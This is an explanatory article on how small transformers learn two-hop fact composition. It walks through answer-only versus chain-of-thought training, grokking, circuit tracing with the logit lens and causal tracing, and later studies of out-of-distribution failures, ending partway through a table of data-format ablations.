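# How small transformers learn two-step reasoning circuits from chain-of-thought training

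## Two-hop questions, written steps, circuits and grokking

A two-hop question requires using two facts in sequence. For example, to name the continent of the country whose capital is Paris, one needs to know that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe. France, the intermediate answer, is called the *bridge entity*. Each fact is an *atomic fact*, which consists of an entity, a relation and another entity, as in (Paris, capital of, France).

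Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, cite several studies in which language models had learned both atomic facts but failed to chain them. The reason is hard to find in large models, because researchers do not control which combinations of facts their training text contains. Wang and colleagues therefore trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts. They used *answer-only training*, in which the target for each two-hop question is only the final answer. Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, repeated that experiment and added a version with *chain-of-thought (CoT) supervision*, in which the target text also contains the bridge entity, before the final answer. The models with CoT supervision learned sooner and answered questions about facts that no training example had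 combined. Yao and colleagues found a two-stage circuit in these models, in which one stage finds the bridge entity and the other uses it.

### How a decoder-only transformer produces an answer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. A decoder-only transformer takes a sequence of tokens and scores how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. In ordinary language models a token is a word or part of a word, but in these experiments each entity and each relation normally has its own token, such as *Paris* or *capital-of*.

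The network turns each token into a list of numbers, the *hidden state* at that position, and a series of layers then revises the list. The main models in both studies follow the design of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, with eight layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. Each layer makes two additions to the hidden states. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the update (leaving out a rescaling step) in a form that comes down to this:

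h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + Feedforward(h′)

Here h denotes the hidden states entering the layer, and h″ denotes those leaving it. Each block adds to the hidden state rather than overwriting it, so information from an early layer can persist to a late one.

Attention carries information between positions. Each layer here has twelve attention heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value from the hidden state at every position. The head compares one position's query with the keys to get weights that add up to one, then takes a weighted average of the values. When nearly all the weight falls on a single position, the head in effect copies information from it. In a decoder-only model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the hidden state above *Paris* cannot depend on any token to its right.

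The feedforward block works on each position separately, roughly like a lookup table that takes the combination of *Paris* and *capital-of* and returns *France*. Attention and feedforward blocks don't divide the work strictly, though. Barez and colleagues write only that attention "primarily" moves and combines information and that feedforward blocks "often" transform it and retrieve facts.

A *forward pass* is one trip through all the layers. The network then converts the last token's hidden state into a score for each possible next token and, in the simplest case, outputs the token with the highest score. To produce a second token, it appends the first to its input and makes another pass.

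Layer order matters for two-hop questions because each layer has its own weights and runs once per pass. Suppose the model retrieves *France* in layer 5. It then has to look up France's continent in layer 6, 7 or 8, and during that pass it can't use a copy of the fact (France, located in, Europe) stored in layer 3. If the model writes *France* out, the token re-enters at the first layer, and every layer can work on it.

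### The worked example and its training strings

The following toy dataset adapts an example from Yao and colleagues. It contains these atomic facts:

- (Paris, capital-of, France) and (France, located-in, Europe)
- (Berlin, capital-of, Germany) and (Germany, located-in, Europe)
- (Munich, city-in, Germany) and (Germany, official-language, German)
- (Lima, capital-of, Peru) and (Peru, located-in, South America)

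The training data includes every atomic fact on its own and three two-hop questions: the continent of the country whose capital is Paris, the continent of the country that contains Munich, and the official language of the country whose capital is Berlin. No two-hop training question involves Lima or Peru.

| Use | Input tokens | Target tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic fact | Paris, capital-of | France |
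| Atomic fact | France, located-in | Europe |
| Two-hop question, answer-only training | Paris, capital-of, located-in | Europe |
| Two-hop question, CoT supervision | Paris, capital-of, located-in | France, Europe |
| In-distribution test | Berlin, capital-of, located-in | Europe (with CoT: Germany, Europe) |
| Out-of-distribution test | Lima, capital-of, located-in | South America (with CoT: Peru, South America) |

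Answer-only and chain-of-thought (CoT) training use the same atomic facts and the same two-hop questions, and differ only in the target for each question. The facts (e₁, r₁, e₂) and (e₂, r₂, e₃) combine into the question (e₁, r₁, r₂), whose answer is e₃. Answer-only training penalises errors in e₃ alone. The CoT loss is the sum of a penalty for errors in the bridge entity e₂, given the question, and a penalty for errors in e₃, given the question and e₂.

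At test time, a model trained with CoT supervision has to generate the bridge entity itself. It receives the three tokens *Lima, capital-of, located-in*, writes a bridge entity, and continues from there. If the bridge is wrong, the final answer will usually be wrong too.

### What the two tests separate

The Berlin question is an *in-distribution (ID) test*. The model never trained on it, but both of its facts appeared in other two-hop training questions. The language question used Berlin to Germany, and the Munich question used Germany to Europe. The Lima question is an *out-of-distribution (OOD) test*. The model trained on both of its facts individually, but neither appeared in a two-hop training question.

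The crudest way to get the Paris question right is to store it whole, as if *Paris, capital-of, located-in* were one more atomic fact with the answer *Europe*. A model that did this for every training question would score perfectly in training and have nothing to offer on Berlin. (In the toy data it could guess *Europe* and be lucky. In the actual experiments each relation leads to an entity drawn at random from about 2,000, so guessing gains almost nothing.)

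A model that answers the Berlin question correctly can't be relying on stored answers to whole questions, but its procedure may work only on facts that were chained in training. For instance, the network might hold a second copy of (Germany, located-in, Europe) in its upper layers because answering the Munich question required one. Nothing in training required such a copy of the fact about Peru. A model that correctly answers the Lima question and hundreds like it must therefore have a procedure that applies to any atomic fact it has learned.

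A model that fails on Lima may still have learned the facts. Wang and colleagues' answer-only models reached over 99% accuracy on atomic facts but got no OOD questions right.

Both studies separate ID from OOD in the same way, at a much larger scale. In the main setting, each of 2,000 entities has 20 relations from a set of 200, which makes 40,000 atomic facts. Of these, 95% go into the ID group and 5% into the OOD group. Researchers then combine facts within the ID group and add a random portion of the combinations to the training data.

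The *composed-to-atomic ratio* sets the size of that portion. It is the number of composed training examples divided by the number of atomic facts. Wang and colleagues write it as φ and Yao and colleagues as λ, and both count only ID facts in the denominator. Both studies used a ratio of 7.2 for their main accuracy curves, which gives about 274,000 two-hop training examples for the 38,000 ID facts. On average, each ID fact is then the first hop in about seven examples and the second hop in about seven.

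The procedure Yao and colleagues give for generating their data divides up individual facts, not relations. This does not fit their description of the OOD questions as containing pairs of relations that never occur in training, or their illustration, which asks about the Andes through a relation that no ID fact has. With 200 relations there are 40,000 ordered pairs, so 274,000 training examples cover each pair almost seven times on average. If the division is random, only about one pair in a thousand would be missing from training. This is why the Lima question above has the same two relations as the Paris question. Only its use of these particular facts in a chain is new. The OOD questions are therefore out of distribution in a fairly narrow sense, because their tokens, relations and format are all familiar from training.

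### Circuits and two ways of finding them

Accuracy on the two tests limits what a model could be doing but doesn't show how it does it. To find out how, researchers look for a *circuit*, the subset of a network's internal states and connections that carries out a given computation. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the network's full computation graph. In an answer-only model, a circuit for the Paris question might use the tokens *Paris* and *capital-of* to produce a middle-layer hidden state that holds *France*, then combine that state with *located-in* to produce the final hidden state that holds *Europe*. Most of the network's other states and connections would not be part of this circuit.

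The *logit lens* is a way to read what a hidden state holds. It applies the matrix that normally converts the network's last hidden state into scores over the vocabulary to a hidden state from an earlier layer, after the usual final rescaling. For example, if *France* scores highest for the layer 5 state above *capital-of* in the Paris question, the bridge entity is readable at that point.

The reading does not show that later layers use *France*. In an answer-only model, we should expect to find the bridge entity there even if nothing uses it. Attention only reaches backwards, so the hidden states above *Paris, capital-of* are the same whether *located-in* follows or the input stops. If the input stops there, the model has to output *France*, because that is the atomic fact. In a model that has learned its atomic facts, the hidden state above *capital-of* must therefore encode *France* by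 the last layer, even if the model gets the continent by another route. Failing to read *France* from a state is also only weak evidence that it is absent, since the state can carry information in a form that the output matrix does not pick up.

*Causal tracing* addresses use. Wang and colleagues carry it out in three steps, which on the Paris question go as follows.

1. In the normal run, the model gets *Paris, capital-of, located-in* and answers *Europe*. The researchers record all the hidden states.
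2. In the altered run, they replace the token below the state of interest with another of the same type, chosen so that the answer changes. Paris is twinned with Rome, and Rome is in Italy, so *Paris, twinned-with, located-in* would do, given those facts in the data. They record the hidden states again.
3. They repeat the normal run, but put the layer-5 state from above *twinned-with* in the place of the one above *capital-of*. The remaining layers run as usual, and the researchers check whether the answer is still *Europe*.

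Wang and colleagues did this on 300 training examples and measured the causal strength of the connection as the share of answers that changed. If the answer almost never changes, the state has little influence on it, so they leave the state out of the circuit. Yao and colleagues used the same three steps for models with CoT supervision, once for the pass that produces the bridge entity and again for the pass that produces the final answer.

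A high causal strength shows that the answer depends on that state, but not which part of the state's content matters, because the swap replaces all 768 numbers together. The measure also counts any change of answer, whether to *Italy* or to an unrelated token. Both studies therefore pair it with the logit lens. Even together, the two methods can miss things, and Barez and colleagues warn that a traced pathway may be real and still be one of several that contribute to the same behaviour. A low strength is also ambiguous, because a second pathway may preserve the answer when the first one fails, and a swap that lowers the score for *Europe* but leaves it as the top answer counts as no effect.

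The two methods gave different results for the same hidden state in the answer-only experiment. Wang and colleagues saved copies of their model at intervals and examined those from the point where it had fitted its training examples. The bridge entity was readable in layer 5, above the first relation, throughout that period, but its causal connection to the final answer was very weak at first and grew strong only later. In the toy example, *France* would be readable from the start of that period, but the model would at first arrive at *Europe* mostly without using it.

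### Grokking

That connection strengthened during *grokking*, which is generalisation to unseen examples that arrives long after a model has fitted its training examples. Wang and colleagues credit the discovery to Power and colleagues, who reported it in 2022 on small algorithmic tasks.

A training step is one adjustment of the network's weights after a batch of examples (512 in these experiments). In the main answer-only experiment of Wang and colleagues, accuracy on the training questions passes 99% at around 14,000 steps, which, given the size of the dataset, is about 23 passes through the data. Up to that point, accuracy on ID test questions has not risen above 9.2%. With further training on the same data it keeps rising, and it comes close to 100% at roughly 700,000 steps, about 50 times as many as the training questions needed. Anyone who stopped training at 14,000 steps would conclude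 that the model had only memorised its examples.

This counts as grokking because of the gap between the training and test accuracy curves. A model whose test accuracy rises slowly, but in step with its training accuracy, is only a slow learner. Grokking does not imply that a model can answer OOD questions. In the same experiment, OOD accuracy stayed at zero through two million steps. The term also describes only the behaviour. Wang and colleagues attribute the continued change in a network that already fits its data to competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one.

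### Two meanings of "two stages"

Grokking can be described in two parts, with a model memorising first and generalising later. These parts are different from the two stages of the circuit, though the two descriptions are easy to confuse.

A *stage* of the two-stage circuit is one step of the computation that the finished circuit carries out. When a model trained with CoT supervision answers the Paris question, the first stage produces *France* and the second uses *France* to produce *Europe*. Both stages happen every time the model answers, even long after training has ended.

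A *training phase* is a period of training marked by a change in what the model can do. An answer-only model goes through one phase when it fits its training questions but fails the ID test, and another when its ID accuracy climbs. Each phase happens once in a training run.

Yao and colleagues identified stages in an eight-layer model by applying the logit lens and causal tracing after training, once it could already answer both ID and OOD questions. The same finished circuit could have developed in several ways. The model may have learned to get from Paris to France first and from France to Europe later, or learned both together. It may have stored whole answers at first and dropped them later, or never stored them.

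Choosing between such histories requires following a model while it trains. Accuracy curves are enough to date a change in behaviour, but dating a change inside the network requires examining saved copies from many points in training with the same tools, as Wang and colleagues did for answer-only training. Yao and colleagues suggest that a model with CoT supervision "may undergo a process of memorization" before it picks up the underlying pattern, but they infer this from their accuracy curves and did not trace the circuit at earlier points to check it.

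## Training on answers alone: delayed generalisation and its circuit

The answer-only model of Wang and colleagues learns to answer ID questions long after it has fitted its training questions, and never learns to answer OOD questions. They explain both results in terms of where the network stores its facts, based on experiments that varied the training data and on tracing the circuit in saved copies of the model.

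### How the mix of training data changes the speed

With 2,000 entities and 20 facts about each, each ID fact leads to an entity with 19 ID facts on average. That makes about 722,000 possible ID two-hop questions, and the main run trained on 38% of them. Wang and colleagues then varied that share while keeping the entities and the network the same.

ID accuracy rose sooner at higher composed-to-atomic ratios. At a ratio of 18.0, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on ID questions before it had finished fitting its training examples, so the delay that defines grokking had almost disappeared. That ratio is close to the maximum, since it puts about 95% of all possible ID questions into the training data. At every ratio, the model fitted its training data within 25,000 steps and OOD accuracy stayed at zero.

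A higher ratio also means more training examples in total. To find out which matters, the researchers fixed the ratio at 9.0 and varied the number of entities. The gap between the training curve and the ID curve, counted in passes through the data, hardly changed. Earlier work had tied grokking to a critical amount of data, but Wang and colleagues suggest that the make-up of the data may be the deciding factor. Larger networks needed fewer steps but showed the same pattern. Networks trained on entities with two-token names, like a first name and a last name, also showed it, although generalisation came later when many entities shared a first or last name.

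### The circuit, layer by layer

The researchers applied causal tracing at a ratio of 9.0 to every position in layers 1 to 7. The circuit that remained connects the input, layer 5 and the output. On the Paris question from the toy dataset, it works like this:

1. Above *capital-of*, layers 1 to 5 look up the first fact, (Paris, capital-of, France). By layer 5 the hidden state there holds *France*.
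2. Above *located-in*, the same layers carry the relation forward without using it. In the finished circuit, changing *Paris* or *capital-of* has no effect on what the layer-5 state holds at this position.
3. Layers 6 to 8 combine *France* from one position with *located-in* from the other and look up the second fact, (France, located-in, Europe). The output state above *located-in* then holds *Europe*.

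The early copies of the model already had the first of these steps, but the influence of *France* on the answer was weak at first and grew smoothly during grokking. The researchers also scored the layer-5 state above *located-in* by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the logit lens ranks the relation first among all tokens, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and so on. The average score rose during grokking. Looking up France's continent in the upper layers requires both the entity and the relation, and the relation became easier to read from the layer-5 state as the entity's influence on the answer grew.

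Wang and colleagues infer that grokking is mainly the gradual construction of the second hop in the upper layers. They think that before grokking, the model "very likely" went straight from the three input tokens to the answer. This is less certain, because they didn't trace a memorising circuit and inferred the direct route from the weak link from the bridge entity. Swapping out *France* changes the answer only if the two-hop route outweighs the memorised one, so the measured causal strength could rise because the two-hop route was growing, the memorised route was fading, or both.

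### What happens during the plateau: modular addition

Once a model answers more than 99% of its training questions correctly, building a second hop would seem to improve its training accuracy very little. A simpler task gives the clearest view of what can happen inside a network at that point. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 plus 50 gives 37. The network trained repeatedly on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It fitted them quickly, but accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes.

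They then worked out the algorithm that the trained network uses. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, through the values cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/113. It adds the angles with the usual identities, such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

The score for each candidate answer c is then a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over five values of w, the *key frequencies*. All five cosines equal 1 for the right answer and largely cancel for a wrong one. When the researchers deleted all the other frequencies from the network's output, its loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell by 70%. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss a lot.

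Knowing the finished algorithm made it possible to examine earlier copies of the network in two ways. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept, and it measures how well the general circuit works by itself. *Excluded loss* is the loss on training examples when the key frequencies are removed, and it measures how well the network can still do by memorisation. The two measures divide training into three phases.

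| Training phase | Passes through the data | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall; restricted loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall; training and test loss stay flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly; the weights shrink sharply |

The general circuit therefore forms during the plateau, when the accuracy curves do not show it. Test accuracy jumps only when the network loses what it had memorised, which until then interferes with its answers to new pairs. Nanda and colleagues could date these changes only after training, because both measures depend on the key frequencies of the finished network.

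They link the last two phases to *weight decay*, a standard addition to training that continually pulls the network's weights towards zero. With less weight decay, their networks took much longer to grok, and without it or some other form of regularisation, they did not grok at all. Wang and colleagues also found that stronger weight decay made ID generalisation happen earlier on two-hop questions.

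### Why an efficient circuit wins

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, turn this link into a theory. Training with weight decay minimises a sum:

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2)P²

Here P is the parameter norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), and α sets the strength of the decay. Even when every training answer is right, the prediction loss can still fall if the network raises the score of the right answer further above the others. That takes larger weights, which the second term penalises. A circuit is *efficient* if it produces a given score with a small norm. If two circuits give the same training answers, training can still lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

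A simulation in the same study gives numbers for a small example. Suppose a general circuit at full strength has norm 1 and a memorising circuit at full strength has norm 2. Both produce the same scores on the training examples, so the prediction loss depends only on their combined strength. Call the two strengths g and m and hold their sum at 1. In the simulation the norm of a circuit grows as its strength to the power 1/1.2, which makes the penalty proportional to

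g^(5/3) × 1² + m^(5/3) × 2².

| Strength of general circuit | Strength of memorising circuit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.57 |
| 8/9 | 1/9 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

All four rows fit the training data equally well. The row with the lowest penalty makes the general circuit eight times as strong as the memorising one. This ratio follows from a theorem proved by Varma and colleagues, which with these settings makes the best strength for each circuit proportional to its norm to the power −3. A little memorisation remains because the penalty rises faster than the strength does, so a small amount of any circuit adds almost no penalty. On an unseen question the two circuits produce different answers, and the model gives the general circuit's answer because that circuit is stronger.

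Generalisation is delayed only if the general circuit is slower to learn as well as more efficient. The simulation slows it by giving it a much smaller starting value, so it starts to grow noticeably only at around step 2,500, after the memorising circuit has fitted the training data. With equal starting values, test loss falls together with training loss and there is no grokking. If the general circuit has the larger norm, test loss never falls.

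The simulation has these ingredients built in, so it shows only that they are enough to produce grokking. Better evidence comes from tests by Varma and colleagues on real networks doing modular addition. They predicted that a memorising circuit would need a larger norm as the number of training examples grew, while a general circuit would not. They compared networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorised, with networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric algorithm. The norm needed for a given score rose with dataset size in the first group and stayed level in the second.

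Below some dataset size, memorisation is therefore more efficient than generalisation, and a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising if the dataset shrinks enough. As predicted, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero when networks were trained further on a small subset of the same examples. The subset size at which this happened barely depended on the strength of weight decay. The researchers call this *ungrokking*. They also looked near the threshold for networks that would settle on a mixture of the two circuits. At least six of 200 runs ended with clearly partial generalisation, and one example levelled off at 83% test accuracy.

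Other researchers have observed grokking without any weight decay, which the theory does not cover. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete, and speculate that gradient descent itself also tends towards efficient circuits. Barez and colleagues add that nobody has shown that the quantitative results from grokking experiments hold for the pretraining of large language models, which differs in dataset size, weight decay and the number of passes over the data.

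For two-hop questions, Wang and colleagues use the number of stored facts as a rough measure of a circuit's efficiency. A memorising circuit must store every atomic fact and the answer to every two-hop training question. The two-hop circuit stores every atomic fact in the lower layers and a second copy, in the upper layers, of those used as a second hop in training. With 40,000 atomic facts, 38,000 of them ID, the counts are as follows.

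| Composed-to-atomic ratio | Two-hop training questions | Facts stored if memorising | Facts stored by the two-hop circuit, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 205,200 | 245,200 | 78,000 |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 313,600 | 78,000 |
| 18.0 | 684,000 | 724,000 | 78,000 |

Raising the ratio means memorisation has to store more, while the upper limit on what the two-hop circuit stores doesn't change, so the switch should come sooner, as it did. Doubling the number of entities at a fixed ratio doubles both columns and leaves the comparison unchanged. This also removes most of the apparent conflict between a critical ratio and a critical dataset size. In modular addition, the general circuit stays the same size however many examples there are, so the number of examples determines whether the model switches to it. In the two-hop task, the general circuit has to store facts too, so the switch depends on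 the number of questions per fact.

### Why facts that were never chained stay out of reach

The second copy also explains the OOD failure. On the Lima question, the lower layers look up (Lima, capital-of, Peru) as usual. Wang and colleagues found the bridge entity and the second relation in the same layer-5 states on OOD questions as on ID questions. The upper layers then need (Peru, located-in, South America), but the network learned that fact only as a separate item, which the lower layers can handle alone. No two-hop training question required the fact in the upper layers, so storing it there would not have reduced the loss on any example.

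If this is right, neither more steps nor a higher ratio should help, because neither puts an OOD fact into a second hop. The curves fit this prediction, but they would look the same under other explanations, and the researchers did not directly search the upper layers for the missing copies. They rely more on two further experiments, one with a different task and one with a different network.

In the comparison task, 1,000 entities each have a value for 20 attributes, such as age. The model has to say which of three relations holds between two entities (for age, *younger*, *contemporary* or *older*). As before, the training data includes all the individual facts, but 10% of them never appear in a training comparison. ID accuracy again rises only long after the model has fitted its training data, and a higher ratio again speeds this up. But this time the model also learns to answer OOD questions.

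The circuit is also different. Layers 1 to 5 look up the two entities' values in parallel, each at its own entity's position. Over the same layers, the state at the attribute's position comes to hold the three possible labels. The upper layers then compare the two values and pick a label. Because both lookups happen in the same layers, the network needs only one copy of each fact, and it finds OOD facts in the same place as ID facts.

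The two tasks differ in the number of possible answers (three for a comparison, about 2,000 for a two-hop question) as well as the order of the lookups, so the contrast does not isolate storage as the cause. Wang and colleagues came closer by keeping the two-hop task and changing the network. They made the last four layers use the same weights as the first four, much as in the Universal Transformer, an earlier design that applies one set of weights repeatedly. The eight-layer network then runs one four-layer block twice, so any fact the first run can look up is also stored in the weights of the second.

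At a ratio of 12.6, this model began to answer OOD questions, which the ordinary network never did at any ratio, but it learned to answer them much more slowly than ID questions. The second run has access to the fact about Peru because the weights are shared, but the block learned that fact with the token *Peru* as its input. In the second run, its input is a hidden state for Peru produced by the first run. The missing copy may therefore be only part of the problem. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports OOD errors in models with repeated layers, which a missing copy cannot easily explain.

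## Later tests of the delayed-generalisation account

Wang and colleagues argued that the network failed on out-of-distribution (OOD) questions because its upper layers lacked a copy of the facts. But each OOD question combined two facts that had never been combined with others in training, so a score of zero could not establish which fact caused the failure. In later studies, researchers tested the two hops separately and tried to fix the failure, some by changing the network and others by changing its training data.

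Covering these experiments requires adding two facts to the toy dataset, (Cusco, city-in, Peru) and (Peru, official-language, Spanish). Suppose one training question combines them by asking for the official language of the country that contains Cusco. These two facts are then ID, while (Lima, capital-of, Peru) and (Peru, located-in, South America) remain OOD. There are now four types of test question, named here by whether their first and second facts are ID or OOD.

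| Type | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| ID–ID | Berlin, capital-of, located-in | Europe |
| OOD–ID | Lima, capital-of, official-language | Spanish |
| ID–OOD | Cusco, city-in, located-in | South America |
| OOD–OOD | Lima, capital-of, located-in | South America |

### Whether a general circuit requires the delay

Training a network until it groks is expensive, and He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, asked whether the result justifies the cost. They used a network that applies the same layers repeatedly, since an ordinary one never learns to answer OOD–OOD questions. Their data followed the design of Wang and colleagues, with a composed-to-atomic ratio of 18.0. On OOD–OOD questions, training went through three phases:

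1. By about 100,000 steps, the network had fitted its training questions.
2. Over the next 200,000 steps, the bridge entity became readable in the middle layers. On the Lima question, the logit lens would now show *Peru*.
3. The network then learned to get from the bridge entity to the answer, and its accuracy settled after about a million steps.

The researchers then trained another network with extra two-hop questions that each combined one OOD fact with one ID fact. These questions covered every OOD fact in the test questions, in the same position (first or second hop) as in the test. In the toy data, the OOD–ID and ID–OOD questions would move into the training set, and the OOD–OOD question would stay in the test. Within 300,000 steps, this network was answering test questions, and whenever it was right, the bridge entity was readable in its middle layers.

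He et al. conclude that the network forms a route through the bridge entity early in training for in-distribution facts, and that grokking gradually connects other facts to that route. If so, training can stop once the network has fitted its two-hop examples, provided there are enough of them.

Once the extra training questions chain the OOD facts, those facts are no longer OOD in the sense used so far, so the test becomes an ID test. Wang and colleagues had already found almost no delay on ID questions at a ratio of 18.0. The experiment therefore shows that more examples can replace a long training run, but not that a network can learn to use unchained facts quickly.

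The high ratio also makes it hard to see what happens during a delay on ID questions. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained networks with repeated layers at a ratio of 7.2, where the delay is long. Before ID accuracy rose, their network answered training questions correctly although the bridge entity was not reliably readable. The bridge entity became readable as ID accuracy rose, and OOD accuracy rose much later. Kohli and colleagues interpret this as a change of mechanism from memorisation to two-hop lookup. The two accounts mostly describe different periods, so they conflict less than they seem to. At a moderate ratio, the rise in ID accuracy appears to come with a new mechanism, and OOD accuracy rises later as that mechanism extends to more facts.

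He and colleagues also tested how well the finished circuit handles new knowledge. They trained their networks further on 2,000 new facts about the existing entities, along with 8,000 of the old ID facts and the two-hop questions those old facts can form. No two-hop training question used a new fact. When a test question had a new fact in the first hop and an old one in the second, the networks could often find the bridge entity and complete the answer at once. When the new fact came second, they found the bridge entity but not the answer. A missing copy of the fact in later layers cannot explain this failure, because the layers repeat. Overcoming the failure took either another long period of training or much more data on the new facts and their combinations. The network that had grokked and the one trained with extra questions did equally well.

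In another variant, the extra questions covered OOD facts only as second hops. Accuracy on OOD–OOD questions again rose long after the network had fitted its training data, but the bridge entity was not readable in the middle layers when the network answered correctly. In the transfer test, this network memorised the new facts but did not learn to combine them with old ones. He and colleagues call this "fake grokking", and conclude that grokking and a circuit that runs through the bridge entity can each occur without the other.

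The evidence that the circuit can form without a long delay is fairly good. It is less clear that grokking can occur without the circuit, because the researchers relied on the logit lens, which can miss a bridge entity. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, for example, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) removed the single ID facts from training but kept the two-hop questions built from them. Their network could at first output the bridge entity when given only the first half of a question, then lost this ability while its two-hop accuracy kept rising. The poor transfer-test result is better evidence that "fake grokking" involves a different mechanism, but He and colleagues tried only a few ways of adding questions and do not know in general when fake grokking occurs.

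### Which hop fails

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary eight-layer network for 3.5 million steps at a ratio of 7.2 and scored the four types of question separately. Accuracy on ID–ID questions rose first, reaching 100%, and accuracy on OOD–ID questions rose later, to over 80%. Accuracy on ID–OOD and OOD–OOD questions stayed near zero throughout. In the toy example, the network would learn to name Peru's language when the question starts from Lima, but it would not learn to name Peru's continent, even when the question starts from Cusco.

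Ye and colleagues had reported this asymmetry in 2025. They also removed a set of facts from the second hops of training questions, while keeping them as single facts and as first hops. The network then failed on questions that needed one of these facts in the second hop, but its other answers did not get worse. The network could therefore use a fact in the second hop only if it had appeared there in training, and it learned to do so sooner for facts that appeared there more often.

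Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens at each layer, at the positions of both relations, to find where the network represents the bridge entity. By layer 5, the state at the first relation decoded strongly to the bridge entity. After layer 5, the decoded output at the second relation shifted away from that relation and towards the final answer. They therefore took the layer-5 state at the first relation as the network's representation of the bridge entity, which agrees with the circuit Wang and colleagues had traced.

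They next tested whether the network represents an entity in the same way whichever fact leads to it. On the training question *Cusco, city-in, official-language*, this would mean replacing the layer-5 state above *city-in* with the state that (Lima, capital-of, Peru) produces above *capital-of*. If the two states for Peru are interchangeable, the answer should still be *Spanish*. Early in training, these swaps mostly failed. Swaps using states from ID facts began to work as ID–ID accuracy rose, and those using states from OOD facts began to work later, as OOD–ID accuracy rose. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, which confirmed that the network was using the state.

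Success with an OOD first hop seems to depend on many more facts being ID than OOD. Ye and colleagues observed it when 80% of the facts were ID, but not when 50% or 30% were. They think the states for OOD facts are gradually drawn towards those that ID facts have already established for the same entities.

An OOD second hop fails because single facts teach the upper layers only to turn the lower layers' result into an output. Zhang and colleagues support this with two measurements. For single facts, a linear function of the network's layer-5 state predicted its final state almost perfectly, but it did much worse for two-hop questions. They also blocked attention from the last relation to the token before it in layers 6 to 8. Accuracy on single facts barely changed, while accuracy on two-hop questions fell nearly to zero. This is evidence that the network can store a fact without being able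 to look it up in its upper layers, and it is more direct than the evidence from the accuracy curves.

Training the upper layers to do that lookup should then repair the second hop. After the network's 3.5 million training steps, Zhang and colleagues trained layers 6 to 8 on OOD facts, with hidden states for the entity and relation as input instead of tokens. After 7,750 more steps, accuracy had improved substantially on both types of question that the network had failed. This training included no two-hop questions with OOD facts, but it required hidden states from a network that already generalised well.

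In a simpler version, the researchers also fed the token embeddings of single facts (the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the network's input) directly into layer 5 throughout training. Accuracy reached nearly 100% on ID–OOD questions, but only about 6% on OOD–ID and 4% on OOD–OOD questions. The upper layers could look up OOD facts, but the extra training had interfered with the use of those facts in the first hop.

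### What a late rise in accuracy indicates

In modular addition, the general circuit formed before test accuracy jumped. Two-hop networks can also contain part of the circuit before they can use it. Ye and colleagues could read the bridge entity from the layer 5 state for 92% of in-distribution first hops while their network was still only memorising. They then moved that state into a different question and checked whether the network gave the answer implied by the new bridge entity. It almost never did during memorisation, and began to do so only once it generalised.

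The later rise in accuracy on OOD–ID questions has a different cause. By then the network can already look up Peru's official language in its upper layers, because ID questions required it. Accuracy rises because the state for Peru reached from Lima becomes similar enough to the state reached from Cusco for the same lookup circuit to work on both.

A sudden rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a circuit has just formed. The same rise could come from a circuit that formed earlier, from one that is taking in more facts, or perhaps from a route that does not use the bridge entity. For ID–ID questions at moderate ratios, there is separate evidence that the circuit does form around the time accuracy rises. Wang and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both swapped hidden states in saved copies of the network and found that the bridge entity's influence on the answer grew in the same period.

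### Changing only the training data

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept the ordinary eight-layer network and changed only the format of the single facts. Each fact appeared in its usual form and also in a second form that begins with a placeholder token:

- Usual form: *Peru, located-in*, with the target *South America*
- Added form: *placeholder, Peru, located-in*, with the target *South America*

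In the added form, *located-in* is the third token, as in a two-hop question, and *Peru* is the second, where the circuit holds the bridge entity. Both ID and OOD facts appeared in this form, but training still included no two-hop question with an OOD fact.

The main experiment used a small dataset of 200 entities, each with all 20 relations, at a ratio of 12.6. With the usual data, accuracy on OOD–OOD questions stayed near zero. With the added strings, it reached 100%, again after a long delay. This is a small test, since the dataset yields only about 200 questions made from two OOD facts. On a full-size dataset like that of Wang and colleagues, OOD accuracy began to rise later and had not reached 100% when training stopped. Venuto and Venuto expect that it would with more training, but they lacked the computing power to check.

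They also removed parts of the change to see which ones mattered.

| Training data | OOD result, small dataset | OOD result, full-size dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Added form for OOD facts only | No generalisation | No generalisation |
| Added form for all ID facts and some OOD facts | Partial generalisation | No generalisation |
| Added form for all facts, but no two-hop questions | No generalisation, and ID questions fail too | Not tried |

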